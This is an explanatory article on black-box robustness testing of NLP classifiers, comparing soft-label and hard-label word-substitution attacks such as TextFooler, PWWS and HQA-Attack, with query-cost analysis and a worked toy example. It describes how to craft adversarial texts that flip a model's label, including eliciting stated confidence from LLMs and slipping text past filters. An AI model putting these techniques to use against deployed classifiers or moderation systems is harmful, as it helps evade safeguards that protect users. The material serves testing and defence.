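# Hard-label and soft-label black-box robustness testing of NLP software

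## Robustness testing of text classifiers and what the tester can see

Robustness testing of natural language processing (NLP) software checks whether small, harmless changes to a text change the software's output. The tester takes a text that the software classifies correctly, changes a few words without changing the meaning, and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. Black-box testing, in which the tester has no access to the software's internals, takes two forms. In hard-label testing, the software returns only the predicted class for each altered text, such as "positive". In soft-label testing, it also returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class, and the tester can use these scores to choose the next change.

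NLP software here means any program in which a trained model makes the decisions about text, such as sorting news by topic or telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones. The model may be a deep neural network (DNN) trained for that one task or a large language model (LLM) that receives the task as a written instruction. Either is the "model under test", though many papers call it the victim, target or threat model, terms borrowed from computer security.

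### Why the rules cannot be read

A hand-written spam filter might contain a line that blocks every message with a certain phrase, and a reviewer can find and check that line. A trained model has no such line because, as the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) explains, its decision logic comes from running a training procedure on data. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2023), who present *LEAP*, a test method for DNN-based software, note that developers have trouble assuring the quality of these rules with traditional testing because they never designed them. A reviewer who opened the model would find a very long list of numbers. The base version of BERT, a language model that many of these studies test, has 110 million of them.

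A second difficulty is the oracle problem. An oracle is a way to determine the correct output for a test input, and *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) describes cases where checking a result is extremely hard or impossible. For text, someone would have to read and label every new test input, and companies usually pay outside firms to do this. Testers can avoid this labelling by using a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. In robustness testing, the rule is that two texts with the same meaning should get the same label, so the original text's label serves as the expected result for the new one.

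The rule that an edit which preserves meaning also preserves the correct label has exceptions. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The rule is much more reliable for classifying sentiment or news topic, provided the edit does preserve the meaning.

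Definitions of failure also vary a little. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) defines failure as an output that differs from the original output, while other work defines it as a wrong output. Testers usually make the two definitions agree by starting only from texts that the model classifies correctly, so that any change of class is an error. That change is called a label flip, and the altered text that produces it is an adversarial test case. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a BERT-based classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect".

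### The test as a search

Write x for the original text, x′ for an altered one and f(x) for the label that the model gives to x. Let C(x) be the set of altered texts that the tester is prepared to accept, and d(x, x′) the size of the change. The test is then a search:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ in C(x), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

In words, find the smallest acceptable change that flips the label. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TextHacker*, measure the size of the change by the share of altered words. For a text of n words,

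d(x, x′) = (1/n) · (number of positions i at which w′ᵢ ≠ wᵢ).

Few methods find the true minimum, and some do little to search for it. Yu and colleagues also give a looser version, in which any flip counts as long as d stays under a fixed limit. TextFooler, a widely used method from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), replaces words one at a time and stops at the first flip.

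A text usually has too many possible alterations to check them all. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that if a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, there are (T+1)^W − 1 altered texts. A twenty-word review with ten substitutes per word has about 6.7 × 10²⁰, which would take more than twenty million years to check at a million per second. Every practical method is therefore a heuristic that searches a tiny part of the space, and a search that finds no failure does not prove that the model is robust on that text.

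The TextAttack software divides such a test into four parts. A goal function determines whether an output counts as a failure, a transformation proposes changes, constraints reject unacceptable ones, and a search method selects what to try next. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published methods from these parts. Hard-label and soft-label testing can share the first three parts but need different search methods, because only a soft-label search can use confidence scores.

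### Which changes are allowed

Most methods swap words for synonyms. Some take the synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English words by shared sense. Others use word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that synonyms lie close together. Neither source shows which sense a word has in a particular sentence. One of the LEAP test cases changes "Web site" to "vane site" in a financial news item (both "web" and "vane" can name the flat part of a feather) and changes the magazine title Business Week to "job Week". BERT's prediction moved from science and technology, at 0.983, to business, at 0.998. The label flipped, but this may not be a fair test because the replacements don't match what the original words meant in context.

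Constraints exist to keep such cases out. TextFooler applies them in sequence:

1. Skip stop words, very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them wrecks the grammar.
2. For each remaining word, collect up to 50 synonyms whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original (1 would mean that the two point in the same direction).
3. Keep only synonyms with the same part of speech.
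4. Put each one into the sentence, and keep it only if the whole sentence stays close enough to its predecessor according to a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a single list of numbers.

Many methods add a maximum change rate, a cap on the share of words they may alter.

One character-level method that the LEAP study uses for comparison swaps two neighbouring letters inside a word, drops a letter, inserts one, or replaces one with its neighbour on the keyboard. The result is a typo that a human reader corrects almost without noticing, and the natural constraint is a limit on the number of edited characters.

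An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how strict its constraints are. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of the text. The average was 3.28, below the researchers' minimum of 4. They then raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. The share of successful attacks on BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on a set of short film reviews, and by between 71 and 88 percentage points on four other datasets. Much of the fragility found by the looser test therefore came from loose synonyms, but a classifier that fails on one review in ten after a faithful rewording still has a defect.

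### Levels of access

White-box access gives the tester the most information. The tester has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes. Jin and colleagues remark that finding the words that matter is then trivial. In black-box testing, the tester can only submit texts and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides black-box attacks by what those outputs contain. Score-based attacks receive confidence scores (or logits, the raw numbers behind them), while decision-based attacks receive only the final label. These are the security terms for the soft-label and hard-label settings. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) makes the same division and argues for the label-only category on the grounds that deployed systems rarely expose their scores. Score-based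 methods for text nevertheless came first.

A soft label includes both the predicted class and the scores. Hard-label methods need only the class, so they also work when scores are available, but methods that need scores can't run on labels alone. Testers who can see scores can estimate a word's importance, usually by deleting the word and measuring how far the confidence falls. This test is mostly uninformative when only the label is visible because, as Yu and colleagues observe, replacing words in the original text usually leaves the label unchanged.

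What a score means depends on where it comes from. A task-specific classifier computes one for every class as part of its normal output, but an LLM behind a chat interface may return only text, so the tester has to ask for a score. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing*, use a prompt that requests the label and a score for each class, to three decimal places, with no explanation. These scores are stated confidences. They read a score of 0.85 for "sports" as 85% certainty, which is justified only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the answers it gives at that score are right.

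### How testers measure the result

The main measure is the success rate, the share of correctly classified texts for which the method finds a label flip. Some papers instead report accuracy before and after the attack, from which the success rate can be calculated. Jin and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a loss of 74.5 points out of 86.0, which gives a success rate of 86.6%. A high rate means that the method is effective and the model is not robust to it. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the constraints, since a looser definition of an acceptable change gives the search more texts to choose from. Yoo and colleagues complain that papers have often changed the search method and the constraints at the same time.

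Change rate (or perturbation rate) is the average share of words altered, and researchers normally compute it over successful cases only. This favors methods that make few changes, even if they often fail. On a compressed version of BERT trained on long film reviews, the character-edit method in the LEAP study changed 3.4% of the words, against 11.5% for LEAP. But it succeeded on only 18.8% of the texts, compared with 91% for LEAP, so the two averages cover very different sets of reviews.

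For semantic similarity, testers run both texts through a sentence encoder and take the cosine between the results. TextFooler's successful attacks on BERT averaged 0.65 on short reviews and 0.86 on long ones, where a few altered words weigh less. Perplexity measures fluency. A language model estimates the probability p of each word given the words before it, and

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ).

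A perplexity of 50 means that the language model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text. Perplexity also depends heavily on the material, so comparing it across datasets is pointless. LEAP's test cases for BERT, for example, scored about 44 on long film reviews and 2,076 on single lines of poetry.

The last measure is the query count, the number of times the method calls the model under test. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 calls for reviews of around 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of around 885. Where calls cost money, or the provider limits them, the tester sets a query budget, a maximum per text. This limit affects hard-label methods most. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) states that hard-label attacks can require up to tens of thousands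 of very similar queries, although NIST reports recent black-box techniques that typically need fewer than 1,000. Both figures describe attacks on classifiers in general, not text classifiers specifically.

### A toy classifier

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, makes the difference in access concrete. The text is "a clever and moving film". The classifier adds up a weight for each word to get a score s: "clever" counts 1.0, "moving" 1.2, and the other words 0. It then converts the score into a confidence,

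P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−s),

and predicts "positive" whenever that is above 0.5. Here s = 2.2 and P(positive) = 0.900. The decision boundary, the dividing line at which the predicted class changes, lies at s = 0.

The tester may replace "clever" with "cunning" (weight −0.4), "moving" with "touching" (0.5) or "stirring" (−0.3), and "film" with "picture" (−0.2). "A" and "and" are stop words, so the tester leaves them unchanged. "Stirring" is clearly praise, but the classifier scores it as criticism, the kind of fault a robustness test is meant to expose. These options give 2 × 3 × 2 − 1 = 11 altered texts, four of which differ from the original by one word.

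| Text | s | P(positive) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a clever and moving film | 2.2 | 0.900 | positive |
| a **cunning** and moving film | 0.8 | 0.690 | positive |
| a clever and **touching** film | 1.5 | 0.818 | positive |
| a clever and **stirring** film | 0.7 | 0.668 | positive |
| a clever and moving **picture** | 2.0 | 0.881 | positive |

No single replacement flips the label. The score has to fall by more than 2.2, but the best single change, "stirring", lowers it by only 1.5 and leaves the confidence at 0.668. Any adversarial test case for this text must therefore change at least two of its five words, a change rate of 40% or more.

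A hard-label tester who tries all four replacements sees only the label "positive" each time and can't tell that replacing "stirring" moved the input most of the way to the decision boundary, while replacing "picture" barely moved it. A soft-label tester making the same four queries sees the confidence drop by 0.232 for "stirring", 0.210 for "cunning", 0.083 for "touching" and 0.019 for "picture", and so knows which words to work on next.

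## Which setting came first, and why hard-label attacks gained ground

Confidence scores make the search easier, but many recent methods don't use them. In their 2024 paper on AORTA, a framework for running older test methods on LLM-based software, Xiao and colleagues write that current research on DNN-based software "focuses on the hard label scenario". They give this as the reason most of the 17 existing methods in AORTA date from before 2022, and offer their own confidence-guided testing as the alternative.

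None of the three papers they cite for the claim supports it directly. *TextHacker* (Yu and colleagues, 2022) called the hard-label setting "rarely investigated" and said existing attacks usually relied on gradients or confidence scores. There were so few hard-label methods to compare it with that the experiments also included two score-based ones. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the December 2023 NeurIPS conference, described the research as "still in the embryonic stage", with "only a few methods" available. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) said previous attacks on text used gradients or confidence scores. It named four earlier hard-label methods but did not say which setting was more common.

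The three citations show that several teams were working on hard labels in 2022 and 2023. But even a small field can produce most of the new methods in a given year, so the claim has to be checked against dates and counts.

### Scores first, then labels

According to *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022), researchers gradually made the attacker's position more realistic, first by moving from white-box to black-box attacks. Early black-box methods usually needed the probabilities of all classes, and methods that needed only the predicted label came later.

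Soft-label attacks, which read the model's confidence scores during the search, mostly came first. In 2018, DeepWordBug used these scores to find the important words in a text and then altered their characters. The same year, Alzantot and colleagues used the probability of the target label to guide a genetic algorithm, which combines the best altered texts to produce better ones. PWWS, TextBugger and TextFooler followed in 2019. A particle-swarm attack came out in 2020, as did BAE and BERT-Attack, which take their replacement words from a language model.

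One label-only method predates the score-based attacks. In 2017, Zhao, Dua and Singh attacked text models using only the models' decisions and a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, call it the only relevant earlier attack of this type, but object that such networks are very hard to train and that the method needs access to training data. Score-based methods were therefore the first attacks to need only query access to the model, but they weren't the first to work without gradients.

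Two papers from 2020 each claim to be the first to attack text classifiers in the hard-label setting. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) made the claim in August. Its method first classifies sentences separately and in combination to find out which ones support the overall label. Saxena tested it on three kinds of classifier with two sets of film reviews, and it lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points in every case. In December, Maheshwary and colleagues made the same claim for a method that starts from a heavily altered text that the classifier mislabels, then makes it more like the original.

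Later authors haven't settled which hard-label attack on text came first. Yu and colleagues cite both papers, but Liu and colleagues call the December method the first. That method appears in later papers as HLBB, HLGA and HLA, so readers comparing results tables may mistake it for three methods.

New hard-label methods then appeared steadily. Ye and colleagues published TextHoaxer in 2022, the same year as LeapAttack and TextHacker. LimeAttack followed in August 2023 and HQA-Attack a few months later. The table groups the better-known methods by period and by the output they need.

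| Period | Need confidence scores | Need only labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | DeepWordBug, Alzantot's genetic attack, PWWS, TextBugger, TextFooler | Zhao, Dua and Singh's method |
| 2020–2021 | Particle-swarm attack, BAE, BERT-Attack, CLARE | TextDecepter, HLBB |
| 2022–2024 | LEAP, AORTA's own search method | TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, TextHacker, LimeAttack, HQA-Attack |
| 2025–2026 | Attacks on the stated confidence of LLMs, faster word selection | PivotAttack, LBA, OASIS |

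Score-based work continued while hard-label attacks gained ground. Maheshwary and colleagues published a score-based attack in 2020, the same year as their hard-label paper. LEAP, published in 2023 by a team that overlaps with AORTA's, searches with a particle swarm, and Xiao and colleagues list it as a soft-label method. Zhu and colleagues cite two more score-based papers from 2023, one of which shares three authors with LimeAttack. These researchers took up the hard-label setting without abandoning the score-based one.

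Both lines of work have continued since. *Confidence Elicitation* (February 2025) describes a soft-label search on LLMs that asks the model to state its confidence. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (July 2025) adapts TextFooler and TextBugger to use stated confidence instead of class probabilities. The classic form of score-based attack is still in use. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (September 2025) assumes that every query returns a prediction with a probability, and looks for ways to find the important words with fewer queries.

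On the hard-label side, *PivotAttack* appeared in March 2026. It starts from the original text and looks for a small group of words that keep the prediction from changing. In July, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added a sampling method in *LBA*. In August, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) searched in *OASIS* for the best sequence of three attacks drawn from seven existing hard-label ones, reasoning that different methods succeed on different texts. In 2022, Yu and colleagues had only two hard-label attacks to compare theirs with.

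### How many methods of each kind

A rough count is possible from the related-work sections of hard-label papers, where the authors list earlier methods by type.

| Paper | Score-based works listed | Label-only works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues, 2020 | 8 | 1 |
| Yu and colleagues, 2022 | 7 | 3 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | 8 | 6 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 9 | 11 |

In the table, the number of score-based works hardly changes over six years, while the number of hard-label works grows from one to eleven. Only one of the eight score-based works that Guo and colleagues cite is from 2022 or later, compared with five of their six hard-label works.

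These lists are weak evidence about the whole field. All four papers propose hard-label attacks, so their authors had reason to cover those thoroughly and to represent score-based attacks by the classic ones. The list by Guo and colleagues includes none of the 2023 score-based papers mentioned above. Authors also disagree about how to classify attacks. Chen and colleagues discuss score-based attacks under the heading "White-box Attacks", although they correctly describe them as black-box. They also list SemAttack as hard-label, whereas Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, list it as score-based.

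With those reservations, the AORTA paper's claim fairly describes new word-substitution attacks between 2022 and about 2024, most of which were probably hard-label. It would be wrong for 2018 to 2020, when nearly all black-box attacks on text used scores, and it is wrong for the literature as a whole, in which the score-based methods of those years are still the standard comparisons. Even between 2022 and 2024, saying that hard-label work "dominated" robustness testing would be an overstatement, since score-based papers kept appearing.

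Another, more practical explanation for the age of AORTA's methods is that older methods with working code are easier to move into a new framework than recent ones, whatever the trend in research. Xiao and colleagues modelled AORTA's design on TextAttack, which already included reimplemented attacks. Zhu and colleagues used the same toolkit to run their score-based comparisons. Some of the ported methods also rely little on confidence scores. Of the five that Xiao and colleagues compared in detail, StressTest creates its test texts from heuristic rules, logical formulas and random noise, and CheckList works from a list of linguistic capabilities the software should have.

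### Why researchers gave up the scores

Hard-label papers nearly always justify the setting by saying that real systems don't show their scores. Maheshwary and colleagues call the assumption that scores are available "not realistic". Ye and colleagues write that companies deploy their models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call another, and that users of these APIs can't see the probabilities. Liu and colleagues state that most real APIs don't return the scores, and Guo and colleagues were still making the point in July 2026. Zhu and colleagues describe scores as "unavailable in the real world".

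These statements come with very little evidence. Zhu and colleagues cite a paper by Ye's group, but Ye and colleagues assert the point in TextHoaxer without a source. Liu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues also give no source. Researchers seem to have taken the argument from earlier introductions without anyone reporting a survey of services. It may still be correct for many systems, but its repetition across papers is not further evidence for it.

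Bethany and colleagues study fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence, compare it with the claim, and return only a verdict of true or false. TextFooler and similar methods can't run directly on these systems, so the researchers ran them against a substitute model and submitted the resulting texts to the real target. Against modern LLM-based systems, at most 3.90% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 19.95% to 40.34% for the researchers' own method, which uses only the verdicts.

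The result shows what can happen to a score-based method when the scores are missing. But the new method has an LLM rewrite whole sentences, while the older ones change single words or characters, so the result isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds of feedback. Bethany and colleagues call the comparison "structurally asymmetric".

Researchers also began to limit the number of queries to make tests more realistic, which gave those working on hard-label attacks a new problem to solve. Ye and colleagues complained that earlier hard-label work had assumed unlimited access, although providers restrict queries to protect their systems. They set a limit of 1,000 queries per text. For tests on commercial services, Liu and colleagues allowed 350, and Bethany and colleagues allowed ten. Guo and colleagues add that a stream of nearly identical inputs may expose the attacker.

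The same argument can be made against using queries at all. *SEP-Attack* (2026) criticises both soft-label and hard-label methods for needing many queries, and proposes transfer attacks instead, in which the attacker prepares the texts on another model. Six years earlier, Maheshwary and colleagues had dismissed transfer attacks as inefficient and expensive, partly because the attacker has to train that other model. Researchers evidently disagree about which setting is realistic because they disagree about which drawback is most serious.

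Work on images had already shown that labels could be enough. Maheshwary and colleagues credit two 2018 image papers, one by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge and the other by Cheng and colleagues, with exploring the hard-label setting first. Brendel's paper, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, appeared in draft in 2017 and already used the argument about hidden scores. Text research took up the hard-label setting two or three years after image research and reused that argument.

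The image techniques were harder to adapt to text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. An image attack can shift every pixel slightly and check whether the label stays the same. Maheshwary and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because it works directly on discrete words. Ye and colleagues kept the image approach and used a step from a 2019 paper by Cheng and colleagues. Ye and colleagues' attack makes small random shifts in the continuous space of word embeddings, then substitutes the synonym closest to where each shift ends.

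Hard-label attacks probably also gained ground because the early ones had almost no competitors, though this is an inference and none of the papers gives it as a motive. By the end of 2020 there were at least eight score-based attacks on text, and a new one would have had to outperform them. Maheshwary and colleagues stressed that none of the earlier attacks they discussed would work in the hard-label setting, which made the field look open. Later papers found narrower problems within it, such as tight query budgets, combinations of attacks and systems with several stages. Researchers tend to move where results are still easy to distinguish from previous ones, and that would have drawn some of them to hard labels even if every service had published its scores.

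### What commercial services return

The first hard-label paper, from August 2020, contains the clearest evidence against the realism argument in its general form. In it, Saxena concedes that the language APIs of Google, Amazon (AWS) and Microsoft (Azure) provide confidence scores for the classes. These companies are three of the best-known suppliers of ready-made text classification, and their paying customers could have run soft-label tests in 2020.

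Saxena's defence is that the attacker is usually not the person who sees the scores. A social media company might use such a service to detect abusive comments, and it would see the scores, but the person writing the comment would not. Saxena adds that a provider can easily hide the scores to prevent easy attacks. On this view, the same classifier can be soft-label for one person and hard-label for another, depending on what each can see.

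This makes the experiments on commercial services look a little odd. Saxena ran TextDecepter against Google's service. Liu and colleagues tested Google's and Alibaba's with 100 film reviews of at least 20 words each, shortly after writing that most real APIs don't give users the scores. They don't report what either service returned. If Google's service still returned scores, as Saxena described, the researchers had them and chose to ignore them. The experiment legitimately simulates an outsider who sees only labels, but it can't serve as an example of a service that hides its scores.

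Saxena's brief remark about "most real APIs" dates from 2020, before chat-based LLM services existed, so it is not evidence about current interfaces. A claim about most APIs may also be wrong for a particular one, and the only way to know whether a service returns scores today is to look at its responses.

LLMs have weakened the argument in another way. When the provider of a traditional classifier removes its scores, no wording of the input will recover them. With an LLM, a tester can ask for a stated confidence in the prompt, even if the provider publishes no probabilities. *Confidence Elicitation* includes attacks of this kind on a closed model available only through its API.

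Requesting scores requires control of the prompt. A developer who builds a review classifier on a commercial LLM writes the prompt and can add the request. A shopper who submits a review to the finished product supplies only the text to be classified and may see no output at all.

### Attackers, auditors and developers

Most papers on this subject take the attacker's point of view and use "realistic" to mean realistic for an attacker. Someone who tests software before release is in a different position. The table gives the usual access for four kinds of people, though individual systems vary.

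| Position | Usual access to the output |
|---|---|
| User of a finished product, such as a moderated forum | The decision, or only its effect |
| Customer of a text-classification service | The label, and scores if the service returns them |
| Developer building on another company's LLM | Text, including any score that the prompt requests |
| Developer running the model | Labels and scores, and gradients as well |

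The developer in the last row does not need to treat the model as a black box. In the AORTA experiments, for example, Xiao and colleagues tested five LLMs with openly available weights on their own hardware. They defend black-box testing as a practical choice because much LLM-based software reaches its model through an API, and a test that uses only outputs works on both API-based and locally run models. This is a reason not to rely on gradients, but it is no reason to discard confidence scores that the tester already has.

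Some outsiders who see only labels have no hostile intent. *Label Forensics* (2025) describes an investigator who wants to find out what a text classifier's labels cover. The investigator can send ordinary sentences and read the predicted class, but can't see the scores, gradients or model design. An auditor or journalist examining a company's moderation system could easily be in the same position and would need hard-label methods.

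Testers also sometimes lack a score to use. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from operational robustness, which concerns the ordinary variation in what users type, and it studies the second. It generates reworded versions of a programming task description and tries them in order of their distance from the original until the model fails on one. The search uses only whether each output counts as a failure, so the tester has the same kind of yes-or-no feedback as a hard-label attacker, even though nobody is hiding information from the tester.

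When scores exist, whether a test should ignore them depends on its purpose. Suppose a bank wants to know whether customers could get abusive messages past its filter by disguising them. A hard-label test with a realistic query budget estimates that risk, while a soft-label test would use scores that customers can't see. If attacks succeed with labels alone, the bank also learns that hiding the scores won't protect the filter.

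If the bank's developers only want to find and fix faults, it doesn't matter what access a real attacker would have. A classifier that treats "stirring" as criticism has the same defect whether the tester found it with scores, with labels or by luck, and a customer could type the word without intending any attack. Testers should therefore use whatever information finds the most valid failures with acceptable effort.

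## Searching with confidence scores

A tester who can see confidence scores can measure how much each alteration to a text lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. The search then builds on the alterations that lower it most. Greedy methods change a single text word by word, starting with the words that most affect the model's prediction. Population methods keep several dozen altered texts at once and combine the best ones. They usually find more failures than greedy methods, which can stop making progress before they find one, but they need many more queries to the model.

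### Ranking the words

DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) presented in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, finds the important words and then alters them, two steps that later greedy methods kept. Its simplest measure of importance, the Replace-1 score, is how far the model's score falls when a word is replaced with the placeholder "unknown". The alteration is a typo, such as "Artsit" for "Artist". Many models of that period looked words up in a fixed dictionary and treated anything missing from it as "unknown", so the typo had roughly the same effect on them as the placeholder.

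Gao and colleagues also designed scores for recurrent networks, which read a text in order. The head score is the change in the prediction when word i is added to the words before it, and the tail score is the change when it is added to the words after it. Either score can mislead on its own. In the toy classifier from the first section, "moving" has a larger weight than "clever", but its head score is lower (0.169 against 0.231) because "clever" comes first and each further piece of evidence changes the confidence less. The tail score is 0.132 for "clever" and 0.269 for "moving". Adding the two scores with equal weights ranks "moving" first, at 0.438 against 0.363. In the published version, Gao and colleagues report that DeepWordBug reduced accuracy from 99% to around 40% on spam emails and from 87% to about 26% on film reviews.

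TextBugger added whole-word replacements to the misspellings, and TextFooler dropped the misspellings altogether. TextFooler measures importance by deleting the word. If F_Y(X) is the model's score for the correct label Y on text X, and X∖wᵢ is the text without word wᵢ, then

I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)

as long as the deletion leaves the label unchanged. If the deletion alone changes the label to some other class Z, the formula adds the rise in that class's score:

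I(wᵢ) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)] + [F_Z(X∖wᵢ) − F_Z(X)].

TextFooler then takes the words in descending order of importance and tries every permitted synonym of each. If any synonyms flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that most lowers the confidence in Y, if any does, and goes on to the next word.

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, also takes into account how much damage the available synonyms can do. A word may matter a great deal to the model and still have no useful replacement. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, compute two quantities for each word:

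S(wᵢ) = P(Y | x) − P(Y | x with wᵢ set to "unknown")

ΔP*(wᵢ) = P(Y | x) − P(Y | x with wᵢ replaced by its best synonym)

S is the word's saliency, and the best synonym is the one that lowers the confidence most. The method then replaces words in descending order of

H(wᵢ) = [exp(S(wᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(S(wₖ))] · ΔP*(wᵢ).

The fraction turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. A word whose removal lowers the confidence from 1 to 0 gets only e (about 2.7) times the weight of a word with no effect, so in practice the order depends mostly on ΔP*. PWWS chooses every substitute at the start, using the original text, while TextFooler chooses each one using the text as modified so far.

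PWWS replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, but it also swaps names. For example, it replaces a place name with the most frequent place name that never occurs in texts of the correct class. Ren and colleagues regard this as a slight change of meaning. In a news item, the change could be large enough that the model's new label is sometimes correct.

### What the ranking is worth

Ren and colleagues compared several orders for replacing words, using the same synonyms throughout, on a convolutional network that classified film reviews with 86.55% accuracy. Replacing words in reading order reduced accuracy to 10.00% and changed 15.06% of the words. Ranking words by saliency alone reduced accuracy to 9.64% and changed 14.38%, while PWWS reduced it to 5.50% and changed 3.81%. The main benefit of PWWS was that it needed only about a quarter as many replacements to change the predicted label.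 The gain was smaller on news items, where PWWS changed 16.76% of the words and saliency alone changed 20.21%.

Two other experiments seem to conflict on how much word ranking matters. Jin and colleagues removed the ranking from TextFooler and altered words at random. BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews then rose from 11.5% to 68.3%, and they concluded that the attack is ineffective without the ranking. Yoo and colleagues also tried a random order and often found little difference. On the same kind of review, their attack with WordNet synonyms succeeded on 53.4% of texts with a random order and 54.0% with deletion ranking.

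Differences in set-up probably explain most of this. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words that could be altered, so a search that used its changes on unimportant words could make no more. Yoo and colleagues let the random search continue through the whole text, so it could still succeed after unhelpful changes, and it needed no queries to rank the words. Even so, with a larger set of substitutes on long Yelp reviews, the random order succeeded on 72.3% of texts and deletion ranking on 91.9%. A tester who cares about small changes, or works on long texts, has good reason to rank the words first.

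### The greedy search on the toy classifier

On the toy classifier's text, a greedy search that skips the stop words makes these queries:

| Query | Text submitted | P(positive) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a clever and moving film | 0.900 | starting point |
| 2 | a and moving film | 0.769 | importance of "clever": 0.132 |
| 3 | a clever and film | 0.731 | importance of "moving": 0.169 |
| 4 | a clever and moving | 0.900 | importance of "film": 0 |
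| 5 | a clever and **touching** film | 0.818 | first option for "moving" |
| 6 | a clever and **stirring** film | 0.668 | second option, kept |
| 7 | a **cunning** and **stirring** film | 0.332 | only option for "clever": label flips |

(The importances are differences taken before rounding.) The search finds a failure after seven queries and never tries a replacement for "film", because deleting it had no effect. It changes two words, the minimum for this text.

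TextFooler itself also scores the stop words and then discards them, which would bring the total to nine. PWWS would rank the words in the same order, with H at about 0.052 for "moving", 0.045 for "clever" and 0.004 for "film". But it would need to submit at least 11 different texts, because it tries every synonym before replacing anything.

### How the number of queries grows

Take again a text of W words with T permitted substitutes each. A greedy search with deletion ranking needs one query for the original text, W for the deletions and at most T for each word it then tries to replace. The total is at most

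1 + W + W·T,

which grows in proportion to the length of the text. A more thorough greedy search does without a ranking. In every round it tries all substitutes at all unchanged positions and keeps the best single change. The first round costs W·T queries, the second (W − 1)·T, and so on, so the total is at most

1 + T·W(W + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the length. The table gives these ceilings for ten substitutes per word, together with the ones that follow from Yoo and colleagues' growth formulas for population methods with 60 candidates and 20 rounds.

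| Search | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 221 | 2,201 |
| Greedy, all positions each round | 2,101 | 201,001 |
| Genetic algorithm | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | 240,000 | 2,400,000 |

Real searches stop at the first flip and usually stay well below these limits. TextFooler tries up to 50 synonyms per word, which caps it at about 51 queries per word, but against BERT it averaged only about eight per word on short reviews and five on long news articles. PWWS has the same kind of ceiling but benefits less from stopping early, because it uses most of its queries for ranking. On Yelp reviews with the larger set of substitutes, PWWS averaged 1,300 queries per success with a 95.1% success rate, while deletion ranking averaged 364 with a 91.9% success rate.

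### Breeding altered texts

*Semantic Stealth*, a 2024 study of several text attacks, describes PWWS as greedy because it favours the replacement with the largest immediate effect and doesn't necessarily account for later steps. Population methods are meant to avoid this weakness by keeping candidates that aren't yet the best.

The genetic algorithm that Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) describe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* starts with 60 altered copies of the text and runs for at most 20 generations. Its basic operation picks a word at random, favouring words with many near neighbours among the embeddings. It collects up to eight neighbours, keeps the four that best fit the context according to a language model, and inserts the one that most raises the score of the desired wrong label. With two classes, this is the same as lowering confidence in the correct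 one. Each generation then proceeds as follows:

1. Score all 60 candidates, and stop if the best one has flipped the label.
2. Carry the best candidate over unchanged.
3. Draw pairs of parents, with a candidate's chance of selection proportional to its score.
4. Build a child from each pair by taking every word at random from one parent or the other.
5. Apply the basic operation once more to each child.

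On long film reviews, with a cap of 20% on altered words, the algorithm succeeded on 97% of texts and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version, which applied the basic operation repeatedly to a single text, succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. The population therefore helps, but the comparison overstates the benefit a little because the greedy version picked words at random instead of ranking them by importance. Each success took the algorithm 43.5 seconds on average. Twenty volunteers also labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

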